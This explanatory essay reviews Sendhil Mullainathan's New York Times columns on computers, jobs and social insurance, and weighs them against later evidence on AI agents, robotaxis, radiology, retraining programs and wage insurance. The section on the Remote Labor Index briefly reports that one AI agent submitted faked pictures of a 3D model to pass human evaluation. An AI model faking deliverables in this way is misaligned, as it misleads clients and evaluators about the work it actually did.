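# Sendhil Mullainathan's New York Times columns on automation, jobs and the social safety net

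## Who is Sendhil Mullainathan, and what did he first write about computers and jobs?

Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote columns for the New York Times during the 2010s, including a few about how computers would affect people's work. His field is behavioral economics, which uses psychology to explain the decisions people actually make, including bad ones. His first degree, from Cornell, was in computer science, mathematics and economics. Simison (2025), in *The AI Economist*, recounts that he then won a place in MIT's doctoral program in computer science, put it off for a year to try economics at Harvard, and stayed with economics. He joined the Harvard faculty in 2004, left for the University of Chicago in 2018 and has been at MIT since July 2024, according to his MIT School of Engineering profile. He wrote the columns on computers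 and work while he was at Harvard.

Many readers know him for *Scarcity*, the 2013 book he wrote with the psychologist Eldar Shafir. They argue that being short of something, especially money, uses up attention that a person needs for everything else. Harvard Magazine's *The Science of Scarcity* describes an experiment in which shoppers at a New Jersey mall thought about an imaginary car repair and then took a reasoning test. Richer and poorer shoppers scored about the same when the repair cost $300, but the poorer shoppers' scores fell by the equivalent of about 14 IQ points when it cost $3,000. His interest in lost income predates this research. When he was ten, his father lost a job in aerospace because of a new security-clearance rule, and he told Simison that he "became obsessed with the unemployment thing." Around 2012 he turned to machine learning, software that finds patterns in data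 and uses them to predict. He and four colleagues later used it to study which defendants New York judges should release before trial, so he builds the kind of prediction algorithms whose limits he wrote about.

Mullainathan's Times pieces appeared in Economic View and The Upshot. Economic View is a Sunday business column that the paper had turned over to a rotating panel of outside economists. In the announcement, reproduced by Talking Biz News, the Times journalist David Leonhardt promised that the panel would cover daily life as well as policy. The Upshot, a Times site for data-based journalism on politics, policy and economics, opened on April 22, 2014 with Leonhardt as editor. Poynter (2014) quotes his view that many people "don't understand the news as well as they would like." Mullainathan was writing for the paper by the summer of 2013. A Harvard-era biography at Innovations for Poverty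 Action and a later one, from Chicago, at the Psychology of Technology Institute both describe him as a regular contributor, so the columns seem to have run until at least 2018.

*Automation* means using machines or software to do tasks people used to do. *Augmentation* means using such tools to make people better at tasks they still do. *Social insurance* means public programs, usually funded by taxes or contributions, that pay people when a common risk such as job loss, disability or old age affects them. The best-known American example is *Social Security*, the federal program of retirement, survivor and disability benefits, which is funded mostly by a tax on wages. The *safety net* is broader and covers all public support for people who lose income, including social insurance and aid to the poor.

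### The experiment behind the 2014 column

Mullainathan's first column on whether computers would take people's jobs, *Why Computers Won't Be Replacing You Just Yet* (2014), appeared on The Upshot in early July of that year. He opens with two tweets by Al Gore promoting the same article and asks which drew more retweets. One was about people who go online before getting out of bed, and the other was about the size of the cybercrime market. The first drew more. The Upshot offered readers a quiz with 25 more such pairs, which the Penn Social Media Lab (2014) shared along with an excerpt from the column.

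The puzzle came from *The effect of wording on message propagation*, in which the computer scientists Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) asked whether a message's wording affects how far it spreads. Ordinary data cannot settle this, because famous people and popular subjects attract retweets almost regardless of the words. But Twitter users post the same link twice, with different text, surprisingly often. Both tweets in such a pair have the same author and topic, so the main difference between them is the wording.

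Timing could still bias the comparison, since followers might prefer the first tweet as the original or the second as the fresher one. Tan and colleagues checked this by looking at pairs in which the author had posted the same text twice. The two copies got nearly equal numbers of retweets when the second followed within 12 hours and the author had more than 5,000 followers, so the researchers kept only pairs that met both conditions. They then dropped the half with the most similar wording and, from the rest, kept only the pairs with the widest gaps in retweets. This left 11,404 of the 1.77 million pairs for training. They collected another 1,770 pairs in a second round, from different authors, for a final test.

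The algorithm was a logistic regression, a method simple even for its day, which gives each feature of the text a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The features included several thousand single words and word pairs, plus 39 that the researchers designed by hand, such as length, readability and resemblance to newspaper headlines. Random guessing would pick the more successful tweet 50% of the time. The algorithm picked it 66.5% of the time in cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly trained it on most of the pairs and tested it on the rest, and 65.6% of the time on the fresh pairs.

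For comparison, 106 people recruited online judged a separate sample of 100 pairs, and the average person got 61.3% right. Mullainathan rounded the algorithm's score to 67 percent and the human average to 61 percent, and wrote that the algorithm beats humans. That is fair for the average individual, although the people and the algorithm judged different pairs. He left out how people did as a group. Each of the 100 pairs had 39 human judgments, and when Tan and colleagues took the majority verdict on each pair, it was right 73% of the time, which is better than the algorithm's score. The researchers thank Mullainathan for his comments on their work.

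### Why guessing well was not supposed to lead to writing well

Mullainathan was impressed by how little the algorithm had to go on. It had no sense of humor, no ear for phrasing, and no experience of hearing someone complain about a spouse checking a phone at dawn. Yet he thought it shared a weakness with all prediction algorithms. The reason to predict retweets is to write better tweets, and he held that guessing which of two messages will do better is much easier than writing a good one.

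One problem is that correlation is not causation. If a company's employees start formatting their résumés, bankruptcy may be near, but forbidding them to do it would not prevent the bankruptcy. In the Twitter data, longer tweets did better. Mullainathan doubted that anyone should therefore write longer tweets, since length probably reflects having more to say, which is the hard part. Tan and colleagues also remark that padding a tweet with garbage would not help it. Their paired design removes the influence of author and topic, but it cannot separate the effect of one feature of the wording from that of another that tends to come with it.

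He also argued that a successful formula stops working once too many people copy it. Calling food "artisanal" attracted attention until every product used the word, and "please", which predicted retweets in 2014, might stop working once everyone used it. The experiment gives this only partial support. Conformity helped in this sample, since tweets did better when their vocabulary was closer to what was normal on Twitter and when they read like headlines. But his argument was about what happens after thousands of writers copy a formula, which data from one period cannot show.

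Finally, some of the best predictors are useless to a writer because they are themselves signs of popularity. He cites a study of Facebook posts in which a quick first comment was among the strongest signs that many more would follow. Facebook can use this to decide which posts to display.

This argument soundly explains why a popularity predictor is not a recipe for popular writing, but Mullainathan also drew a conclusion about jobs. He listed "Soon computers will be doing my job!" among extrapolations that "are simply not realistic", and put computers writing movies among the expectations that technology was very far from meeting. That conclusion assumes that a machine could learn to write only by the method he describes, which is to learn from data which features make a text succeed and then try to build a text out of them, and he gave no reason to think so.

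### What happened to the argument

The language models that now write essays, reports and computer programs took another route. They are prediction algorithms too, but in the first and longest stage of their training they learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They write by repeating this prediction, adding each result to the text. They do not have to discover why one wording works better than another, because they learn from an enormous body of writing by people who had already dealt with that question, with varying success. The obstacles in the column therefore hold for software that predicts an audience's reaction, but they do not stop software that predicts the text itself, so Mullainathan's claim about all prediction algorithms was too broad.

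*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more demanding attempts to measure how much paid work this amounts to. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had done the work for pay, in 23 categories including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model that can carry out a series of steps with software tools, gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare this product with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's product is at least as good as the human's.

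In October 2025, eleven years after Mullainathan's column, the best agent on the index had an automation rate of 2.5%, which was consistent with his skepticism. *AI打工大排行* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that the leading agent had reached 16.1% by July 2026. At that rate, it matched or beat the professional on about one project in six.

The index is an imperfect test of what he wrote, and it could err in either direction. It includes little writing, since Mazeika and colleagues chose projects partly to avoid the writing and research tasks on which models already did relatively well. They cite earlier work that found models near human parity on writing and administrative tasks, so the automation rate may understate the competition a columnist faces. But they also left out projects that require dealing with a client in person, and work whose results take time to appear,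 such as getting a website to rank higher in search engines. An agent passes if it satisfies an evaluator who has the brief. The index doesn't measure whether the public would share the agent's work, which is what Tan and colleagues measured. Mullainathan's doubts about manufacturing popularity from data could be entirely right even if the automation rate reached 100%.

The newer results also complicate his claim that picking is much easier than making, because judging the work on the index is hard. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the company Scale AI, tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones, and according to 新智元 the automated judges overrated one model nearly threefold. In one case an agent submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which could be caught only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Judging has also become part of production. In the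 July tests a second agent played a demanding client, checking each draft against the brief and sending it back for repairs, and the Center credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. There was a hint of this in 2014, when Tan and colleagues put a simplified version of their algorithm online, which let people use a predictor to write by trying several phrasings of a tweet and keeping the one that scored best.

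The column describes the software of 2014 well. An algorithm that weighs word counts and sentence length could not have written a tweet worth reading, let alone a newspaper column, and readers who expected big data to take their jobs within a few years were wrong. The "just yet" in the headline covers only those few years, but Mullainathan's ending goes further. He compares the new tools to antibiotics, electricity and the computer, and says that such inventions have boundaries "beyond which they can do little." He supports this claim about lasting limits with the shortcomings of one kind of algorithm, which scores finished messages. Research is part of his own job as a professor, so it is a fair test of the claim. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing before their release.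 The evidence shows that the boundary he drew in 2014 was in the wrong place, though not that computers have replaced economists or that completing a project to a client's satisfaction is the same as doing a job. By September 2017 he was arguing that nobody can predict which jobs technology will end.

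## Why did he say to prepare for change itself and not for predicted changes?

In September 2017 Mullainathan published *Get Ready for Technological Upheaval by Expecting the Unimagined*, his fullest column on technology and work. The Las Vegas Sun (2017) reprinted it on September 9. He opens with predictions that self-driving vehicles could eliminate a million or more jobs and that algorithms for decoding MRI scans could endanger a whole medical specialty. Both were stock examples that summer. In July, RealClearPolicy's *The Mother of All Disruptions* (2017) had jokingly advised technology enthusiasts to avoid long conversations with people who drive trucks or read X-rays for a living. Mullainathan objects to building policy on these predictions, though he does not say that either is wrong.

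In 2016 the Times ran several pieces on automation and the safety net that are easy to confuse with Mullainathan's column. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, ended by suggesting that Americans might have to think of Social Security and disability benefits much more broadly. Mullainathan's column came more than a year later. The program it mentions is unemployment insurance, and it contains no proposal about Social Security.

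### The argument, step by step

Mullainathan starts from the premise that people predict technology badly but have an "unlimited" capacity to believe predictions. He says that history and psychology both show this, but his main example is *Star Trek*. Its writers imagined ships that travel faster than light, machines that make any food instantly, and a device that takes people apart atom by atom and reassembles them elsewhere, but they did not imagine a starship that fully drives itself. The Enterprise relies on a navigator, who looks at a view screen much like a car's windshield. This is weak evidence, since a drama needs a crew whether or not its writers foresee automation.

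The job forecasts of the time support him better, because experts studying the same labor market disagreed by a factor of five. Fortune (2016) reported that one prominent study put 47% of American jobs at risk of automation and another put only 9%. Porter traces the lower figure to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, whose paper argued that even the most exposed occupations include many tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers face to face.

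Knowing which tasks computers can do may not be enough to predict what will happen to the people who do them. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did many routine tasks that software can take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Accounting work became more specialized, and inventory work became easier to enter. A forecaster in the early days of office computers could have rightly called both jobs "exposed" and still known very little about what would happen to wages or employment in either.

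Mullainathan then argues that a policy built on one forecast may prepare people for the wrong future. Schools preparing for the future people imagined in 2017 might teach even more programming. That could prove wise, he says, but perhaps in a few decades people will talk to computers instead of programming them, and millions will have learned a skill as outdated as fine penmanship. Experts were divided on what schools should teach. Eleven months earlier, Sundararajan (2016) had predicted in a Times opinion piece, *Invest in Technology With Social Benefits*, that the economy would need less education in science and engineering and more in design thinking, entrepreneurship and creativity.

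He therefore proposes three policies that would help whichever forecast came true. One is to change when people learn. Most people get nearly all their formal education early in life, which makes sense only if the useful skills stay the same. He argues that *human capital*, the skills and knowledge that make a person productive, needs refreshing just as technology does, through education as thorough as what 13-year-olds routinely get. He dismisses short executive courses, TED talks and training programs for narrow groups as too little. For *The long-term jobs killer is not China. It's automation*, the Times reporter Claire Cain Miller (2016) had interviewed a worker whose retraining fell short. Sherry Johnson lost work to machines at a newspaper and then at a factory. She took a computer class at a charity, but it taught her too little and came too late. At 56 she was living on disability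 benefits.

Mullainathan also proposes a safety net that makes changing jobs bearable. A worker who changes jobs may go without pay, look for a new home and school district, and learn a new occupation. He wants to give such people "the peace of mind — and the money" to move. The emphasis on peace of mind fits his research on scarcity, since finding and learning new work takes attention. These difficulties can keep people out of work for good. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* notes that farmers displaced by the tractor could move into factories because the gap in skills was fairly small. When manufacturing shrank over the past 25 years, no neighboring industry was ready to hire its workers, and about 2 million men left the workforce.

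Mullainathan's remaining proposal is to let old firms close. He draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who used the term *creative destruction* for the process in which new firms and methods displace old ones. When a large factory is about to close, governments often subsidize it to keep it open. Mullainathan thinks this slows the spread of new technology. He also thinks governments do it because they worry about the workers, who have little else to fall back on, so the factory serves as a crude form of social insurance. If real insurance let people move easily between jobs, he argues, governments could comfortably let firms close. On this view, innovation needs a safety net as much as the workers it displaces do.

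For example, the previous winter Donald Trump, then president-elect, persuaded United Technologies to keep some jobs at its Carrier business in Indiana instead of moving them to Mexico, and the company agreed to invest $16 million in a factory there. Miller reports that the company's chief executive said the money would go toward automation, which would ultimately mean fewer jobs.

The link between insurance and letting firms fail is the most original part of the column, but it assumes that workers are mainly defending their income, which is only partly true. In October 2026 drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge, Massachusetts, against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Petersen (2026), in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, reports that groups testified about safety as well as economic risks. Better insurance would address only the economic risks. People may also value a particular trade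 or town, and a factory's owners and local officials have their own reasons to want a subsidy.

Mullainathan points to Denmark as a model. In the 1990s it began adopting "flexicurity," which combines easy hiring and firing with income support and help finding new work. He says the United States has "flex-nosecurity." He does not say how much an American version of the Danish system should pay, for how long, to whom, or at what cost. He concedes that the "minutiae of unemployment insurance" are a duller subject than Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

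His approach still relies on some predictions, including that change will be fast and that displaced workers will find other jobs. Someone also has to predict what adults will need to learn, though this is easier than planning a school curriculum because the forecast covers only a few years rather than decades. Still, the column is more cautious than the one from 2014. By the standard he set in 2017, his earlier dismissal of the idea that computers would soon do his job was another overconfident prediction.

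### When does insurance beat a forecast?

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument, since Mullainathan gives none. Suppose an economy has four occupations with 100 workers in each. One occupation will vanish, and all four are equally at risk. The government has $1 million. It can pick an occupation now and retrain its workers at $10,000 each, or it can wait and pay $10,000 to each of the 100 people who lose their jobs. Suppose also that retraining saves a worker $20,000 in lost earnings if the occupation vanishes and is worth nothing if the occupation survives.

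Insurance pays each displaced worker $10,000 whether or not the government guesses right. Retraining gains each worker $20,000 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong. The government guesses right only one time in four, so the average gain from retraining is $5,000.

Retraining would do better than insurance on average only if the government had more than a 50% chance of picking the right occupation. In general, targeted preparation does better on average when the chance that the forecast is right, multiplied by the value of a dollar of well-aimed preparation, is more than the dollar that insurance would pay. Even then, a cautious government might prefer insurance, because being left with nothing is much worse than getting a little less than the best result.

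Spreading the retraining across all four occupations would not solve the problem. Each of the 400 workers would get $2,500 of retraining, and at the same rate of return, those who lost their jobs would be $5,000 better off, half of what insurance pays. Insurance does better because the government spends the money after it knows who needs it. The same logic supports education later in life. If retraining works as well after a job loss as before, the government can wait, retrain the right 100 people and leave each of them $20,000 better off. If late retraining is less than half as effective, the government should give them cash instead.

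Targeted preparation therefore makes sense when a loss is nearly certain, as when a mine's owner has announced its closing date, or when people need years of training before the loss arrives. It also makes sense when the skill would be worth having even if the forecast is wrong, which is the best argument for teaching children to program. The example also assumes that only one occupation disappears. If demand for labor as a whole fell, many more people would have to share the same $1 million.

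### What happened to the jobs he mentioned?

Mullainathan was repeating other people's forecasts about drivers and scan readers, so their record bears on his claim that such forecasts are unreliable.

Some forecasts of lost driving jobs were much larger than his figure of a million or more. Estlund's *What Should We Do After Work?* cites a 2016 forecast that autonomous vehicles would eliminate 5 million. Robotaxis have since become a real but small business. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's commercial fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities (Salvador 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). But in November 2026 California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from freeways because its cars had driven into construction zones, which the regulator called "an imminent hazard to public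 safety" (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. A spokesperson described the restriction as temporary (AFP 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*).

Some drivers already seem worse off. Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*), though the timing alone does not prove that Waymo is the cause. A drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Robotaxis also create some work, and former drivers now clean and service the cars (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo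 Overlords*).

The forecasters were right that self-driving cars would threaten people who drive for a living. But the evidence so far concerns ride-hailing, while the usual example in 2017, which Mullainathan also used, was trucking. Ride-hailing drivers are losing fares and hours more than whole jobs, and most in the United States count as independent contractors, whom regular unemployment insurance does not cover. To pay wherever the loss falls, the insurance Mullainathan proposed would have to reach people who have no employer and have not been laid off. Estlund argues for moving in that direction by extending some benefits beyond employment and shifting their cost away from employers' payrolls.

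The forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, has done worse. Around 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training them. A decade later they are in short supply. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarizes a report by the data vendor MedScout, which found that the shortage is pushing hospitals to buy AI to add capacity, not to replace radiologists. A vendor's market report is weaker evidence than a census of the profession, but this one's findings run against Hinton's advice. Imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, are also in short supply. The San Francisco Bay Area lacks 600 of them, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

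One reason is that finding something on a scan is only part of a radiologist's work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check whether each finding it flags is real. A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have avoided a profession that hospitals now struggle to staff.

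Mullainathan's guess that people might talk to computers instead of programming them came true much sooner than the few decades he allowed. People now describe the software they want in ordinary language, and coding agents write, test and fix it. But programming has not become as outdated as penmanship, which was the second half of his scenario. Demand for software engineers is booming, according to The New York Times' *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, an opinion column from May 2026. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) treat software as the best test of fears about jobs because AI is most capable there. The "won't" in their title is the kind of confident forecast Mullainathan warned against. A strong market for experienced engineers also does not settle what schools should teach children who will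 start work in the 2040s.

In all three cases the technology was easier to foresee than its effect on jobs. Software did learn to drive, read scans and write programs, but anyone who concluded that people doing this work would lose their jobs would have been wrong about radiologists and, so far, about software engineers. This supports Mullainathan's argument, though he picked the examples and three cases cannot show how reliable forecasts are in general.

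### How his position differed from Furman's and from a basic income

Others were already discussing much of what Mullainathan proposed. *Savings Workers from Robots* (2016), in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes the position of Jason Furman, who then chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman expected a transition that would hit low-skilled workers especially hard, but he thought that better labor-market policy could offset the damage and even raise employment and reduce inequality. Meyers and Besanko, in *Adjusting to Automation*, quote him saying that centuries of experience support the traditional arguments against the idea that robots will make people unemployable.

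According to Miller, a White House report on automation released in December 2016 called for better education from early childhood through adult job changes. It also recommended *wage insurance*, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. One man Miller interviewed, Robert Stilwell, had gone from making parts in factories to working as a cashier for much less money. Unemployment benefits stop when someone like him finds work, but wage insurance would still help him.

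Mullainathan and Furman both believed that people would go on working and that policy could ease the transition, but they differed over how much anyone could know in advance. Furman named the group he expected to suffer most, while Mullainathan's argument is a reason not to design policy around such a guess. The progress of coding agents supports Mullainathan's caution, since AI has advanced furthest in a well-paid, highly skilled profession. Furman may still be right about who will lose most, because workers' risk also depends on how easily they can find other work.

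A *universal basic income*, a minimum payment to every citizen whether or not they work, depends even less on knowing who will lose. The idea was prominent when Mullainathan wrote, though he does not mention it in the column. In June 2016 Swiss voters overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to pay every adult about $2,560 a month. That October Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, argued in the Times that the United States should adopt a basic income as insurance against a difficult transition, according to BIEN, a network that promotes the idea. Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and his colleague Elizabeth Rhodes made a related case in *The Basic Income Hypothesis* (2018), citing automation and a safety net that assumes traditional employment. A basic income would reach the Los Angeles driver whose fares are falling without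 anyone having to establish whether she has lost a job or whether robotaxis are the cause.

The weakness of a basic income is that most of the money goes to people who have lost nothing. In the invented economy with four occupations, sharing $1 million among all 400 workers gives each $2,500, so the 100 who lose their jobs get a quarter of what insurance would pay them. The government would need $4 million to give them the full $10,000 through a basic income. Porter saw the same problem on a national scale and wrote that the United States could pay for a basic income only by shredding the existing safety net or raising taxes to Scandinavian levels.

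The economist Rick McGahey worried that some advocates were willing to give up existing programs. In Naked Capitalism's *Robots, Universal Basic Income, and the Welfare State* (2017), he warned against discarding unemployment insurance and other protections on the assumption that technology would be disruptive enough to justify it, since large disruptions had not yet happened. His warning is close to Mullainathan's reasoning. A modest basic income added to existing programs would help under many possible futures, but replacing those programs with a basic income would be a bet on a single forecast, in which so many people are out of work that insuring individual job losses no longer makes sense. Brookings (2016) had published a package that combined a basic income with accounts for lifelong education and retraining, which would have funded the kind of adult learning Mullainathan proposed a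 year later.

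## Would his proposals on training, insurance and failing firms work?

Researchers have tested policies close to each of Mullainathan's proposals, though rarely the exact version he wanted. The results are most favorable for insurance. Only some forms of training work, Denmark's system depends on rules he left out, and the evidence on letting firms close is mixed.

### Does training adults raise their pay?

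The best results come from sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in one industry where local employers are hiring, such as health care or information technology. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four evaluations of eight such programs, with 6,465 participants in all. Most participants were low-income adults without a college degree. Applicants who passed a screening were given places at random, so those with and without places should have been otherwise similar. In the year after training, those with places earned 14% to 38% more than those without.

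The gains from these sectoral programs mostly lasted, while gains from earlier American training programs tended to fade. The table compares three of the sectoral evaluations with two large trials of federal programs.

| Program | Usual training | Effect on earnings at last follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up | Six months of classes, then a six-month internship | 34% higher in year 5 |
| Project Quest | One to three years at a community college | 15% higher in year 11 |
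| WorkAdvance | 2 to 32 weeks, depending on the provider | 12% higher in year 6 |
| Health Profession Opportunity Grants | Mostly short courses | No detectable gain in year 6 |
| Adult and Dislocated Worker programs | Varied, typically about five months | No significant gain over 30 months |

The sectoral programs worked mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs. WorkAdvance raised annual earnings by $1,965, or 13%, in the second and third years, but raised the number of quarters in which people worked by only 5%. The earnings gains depended heavily on the industry. Per Scholas, a New York provider that taught IT, raised earnings by 31%. It cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the comparison group used, and raised earnings by $28,661 per person over five years. St. Nick's Alliance, in the same city, trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup. It got more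 of them into that work, but the work paid little better than their alternatives, and their earnings did not rise.

The Adult and Dislocated Worker programs are much closer to what a laid-off American is likely to be offered. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes a trial with more than 35,000 people in 28 randomly chosen areas. Access to the programs' training money made no significant difference to earnings. Half of the people with access took a course, compared with 41% of those who could get staff help but no training money from the programs. Mathematica calls the evidence inconclusive because this difference was small. People with access were also more likely to train as truck drivers, the occupation that many forecasters in 2017 expected software to take over.

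The federal health-care grants had a similar problem. Abt Associates' *Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG 1.0) Impact Study* (2022) followed 13,802 people whom local programs had randomly given or denied access to the grant-funded training. Six years later, 37% of those with access worked in health-care occupations, compared with 32% of those without, but the group with access earned no more. Both groups had averaged about seven and a half months in training. The two trials therefore show that a government can pay for a lot of training without adding much to what people would have found for themselves, but they provide little evidence on whether training works.

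Personal help did better than training money in the 28-area trial. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) report in *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs* that people offered individual help from staff earned about $7,100 more over 30 months, a gain of 20%. Mathematica's survey suggests they got only 27 more minutes of one-on-one help, on average, than people offered basic services alone. They also attended more workshops and took more skills assessments, but the earnings gain is still surprisingly large for so little extra attention.

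None of this tests Mullainathan's proposal to give adults an education as thorough as a 13-year-old's. Some evidence does support more thorough training. *How Do the Impacts of Healthcare Training Vary with Credential Length?* found that people in the health-care program who completed long credentials had annual earnings gains about $2,000 larger than those who did not. But people who finish a long course may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect pay. Length alone is also not enough. Katz and colleagues cite a community college program in Arizona whose students earned many more health credentials but had no higher earnings after three years, while Per Scholas got its results with 15 weeks of classes.

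In-depth courses also cost adults more than they cost children, because adults give up wages they need to pay rent. Project Quest's students earned slightly less than the comparison group for the first two years, because most were studying full time. Long courses for adults therefore need income support, which ties Mullainathan's education proposal to his insurance proposal more closely than he made clear.

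The successful programs also fit his argument poorly. He dismissed training for narrow groups as too little, and he distrusted plans that rely on predicting which skills will pay. Sectoral programs serve narrow groups, and their staff have to predict which local employers will be hiring. They can do this because they predict only a short way ahead and can change course. Per Scholas taught computer repair in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and it raised students' earnings both times. Nobody knows whether such programs would work for everyone, because they screen applicants for motivation, reading and math, and most of their students were not mid-career workers who had lost a good job.

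### How much of the loss does insurance cover?

A layoff costs workers much more than the paychecks they miss while looking for work. In 2011 the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security earnings records to estimate how much men with at least three years at an employer lost over the two decades after a mass layoff. The loss equaled 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Some people never return to work. Furman (2017), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation...*, notes that 98% of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work at the peak in the 1950s, but only 89% in 2016. He warns that the "short run" in which displaced workers struggle to find new jobs could last for decades.

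Unemployment insurance covers the beginning of this loss. States run it under federal rules and fund it mainly through payroll taxes on employers. To qualify, people must have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly the previous year, and be looking for work. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, though Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Congress has temporarily extended benefits in past recessions.

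Unemployment insurance usually excludes gig workers and the self-employed, along with many part-time workers and recent graduates who have not earned enough to qualify. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have been eligible had not applied. Some were unsure of the rules, and others gave up on the application, as one would expect from Mullainathan's research on scarcity.

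How much pay the insurance replaces depends on the state and the worker. Equitable Growth reports that Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. Kreiner and Svarer (2022) report in *Danish Flexicurity* that a low-paid single American gets 57% of former take-home pay after three months. The numbers differ partly because states cap the weekly payment, so better-paid workers get back a smaller share.

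Social Security adds little for most people who lose a job in mid-career. Retirement benefits start at 62 at the earliest, and disability benefits require a medical condition that prevents substantial work and is expected to last at least a year. A healthy 45-year-old who loses a job therefore has to rely on unemployment insurance, savings and family. The program helps older workers more. The disability rules ease at 50, and someone laid off at 61 can soon claim retirement benefits, though claiming them at 62 permanently lowers the monthly payment. Retirement benefits also depend on lifetime earnings, so years of lower pay can reduce them, although the formula replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones.

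Neither program deals with the most common long-run problem, a new job that pays less than the old one. Wage insurance does, and the best American evidence on it is encouraging. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Younger workers could get retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, which paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years.

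The researchers compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, using records on 76,500 people. The disability rules also change at 50, so they checked their results against workers whose claims for trade assistance the Labor Department had denied. Those workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. It raised total earnings over four years by more than $18,000, not counting the insurance payments. Workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 on average over those four years.

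People went back to work about three months sooner, and the researchers found no sign that they settled for lower wages. The extra taxes they paid and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost. The estimates apply to people around 50, and a much larger program might crowd out other job seekers. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, an earlier study by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), found that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects in Virginia. That is still a good result for wage insurance, because it doesn't require anyone to guess what workers should learn.

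Mullainathan, though, wanted insurance to help people move easily between careers and cities. Workers eligible for wage insurance were quicker to take whatever work was available, which is valuable, but they were no more likely than ineligible workers to change industries or places.

Unemployment and wage insurance would also leave much of the loss uncovered. A worker who earned $50,000 a year might lose 1.4 years of pay, or $70,000, over the following decades. Unemployment insurance that paid half the old wage for 26 weeks would provide $12,500. If the new job paid $40,000, wage insurance would add $5,000 a year for two years. Together they would cover $22,500, less than a third of the loss, and most American workers do not have wage insurance. The Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers for trade assistance in July 2022, when the program's legal authority ran out.

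Trade assistance also required officials to decide why each job had disappeared, and the workers they turned down looked much like those they approved. *Resilient by Design*, a 2025 proposal, would have the same problem. It calls for longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, so someone would have to establish that AI caused each job loss. If nobody can predict which jobs technology will end, as Mullainathan argues, it makes more sense to insure workers against job loss whatever the cause.

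Benefits at American levels seem to discourage people only slightly from looking for work, though this is a common objection to generous benefits. Equitable Growth cites California records from 2000 to 2020 that show little of this effect, and reports that workers in North Carolina ended up in worse-matched, lower-paid jobs after the state cut its benefits in 2013. But Denmark's benefits were once so generous that the objection was a serious one.

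### What did he leave out about Denmark?

Mullainathan briefly describes flexicurity, dating it to the 1990s and adding that the Danes emphasize lifelong learning. This is roughly true, but Kreiner and Svarer, who have both co-chaired Denmark's official economic council, show that the country had easy firing and generous benefits well before then, and that the combination was failing.

Under the old system, unemployment benefits nominally ended after two and a half years, but people who joined a job program qualified for another two and a half, so benefits could continue almost indefinitely. Unemployment averaged more than 10% from 1980 to 1994. A survey in the early 1990s found that 40% of people receiving unemployment insurance were not looking for work, not ready to take it, or both.

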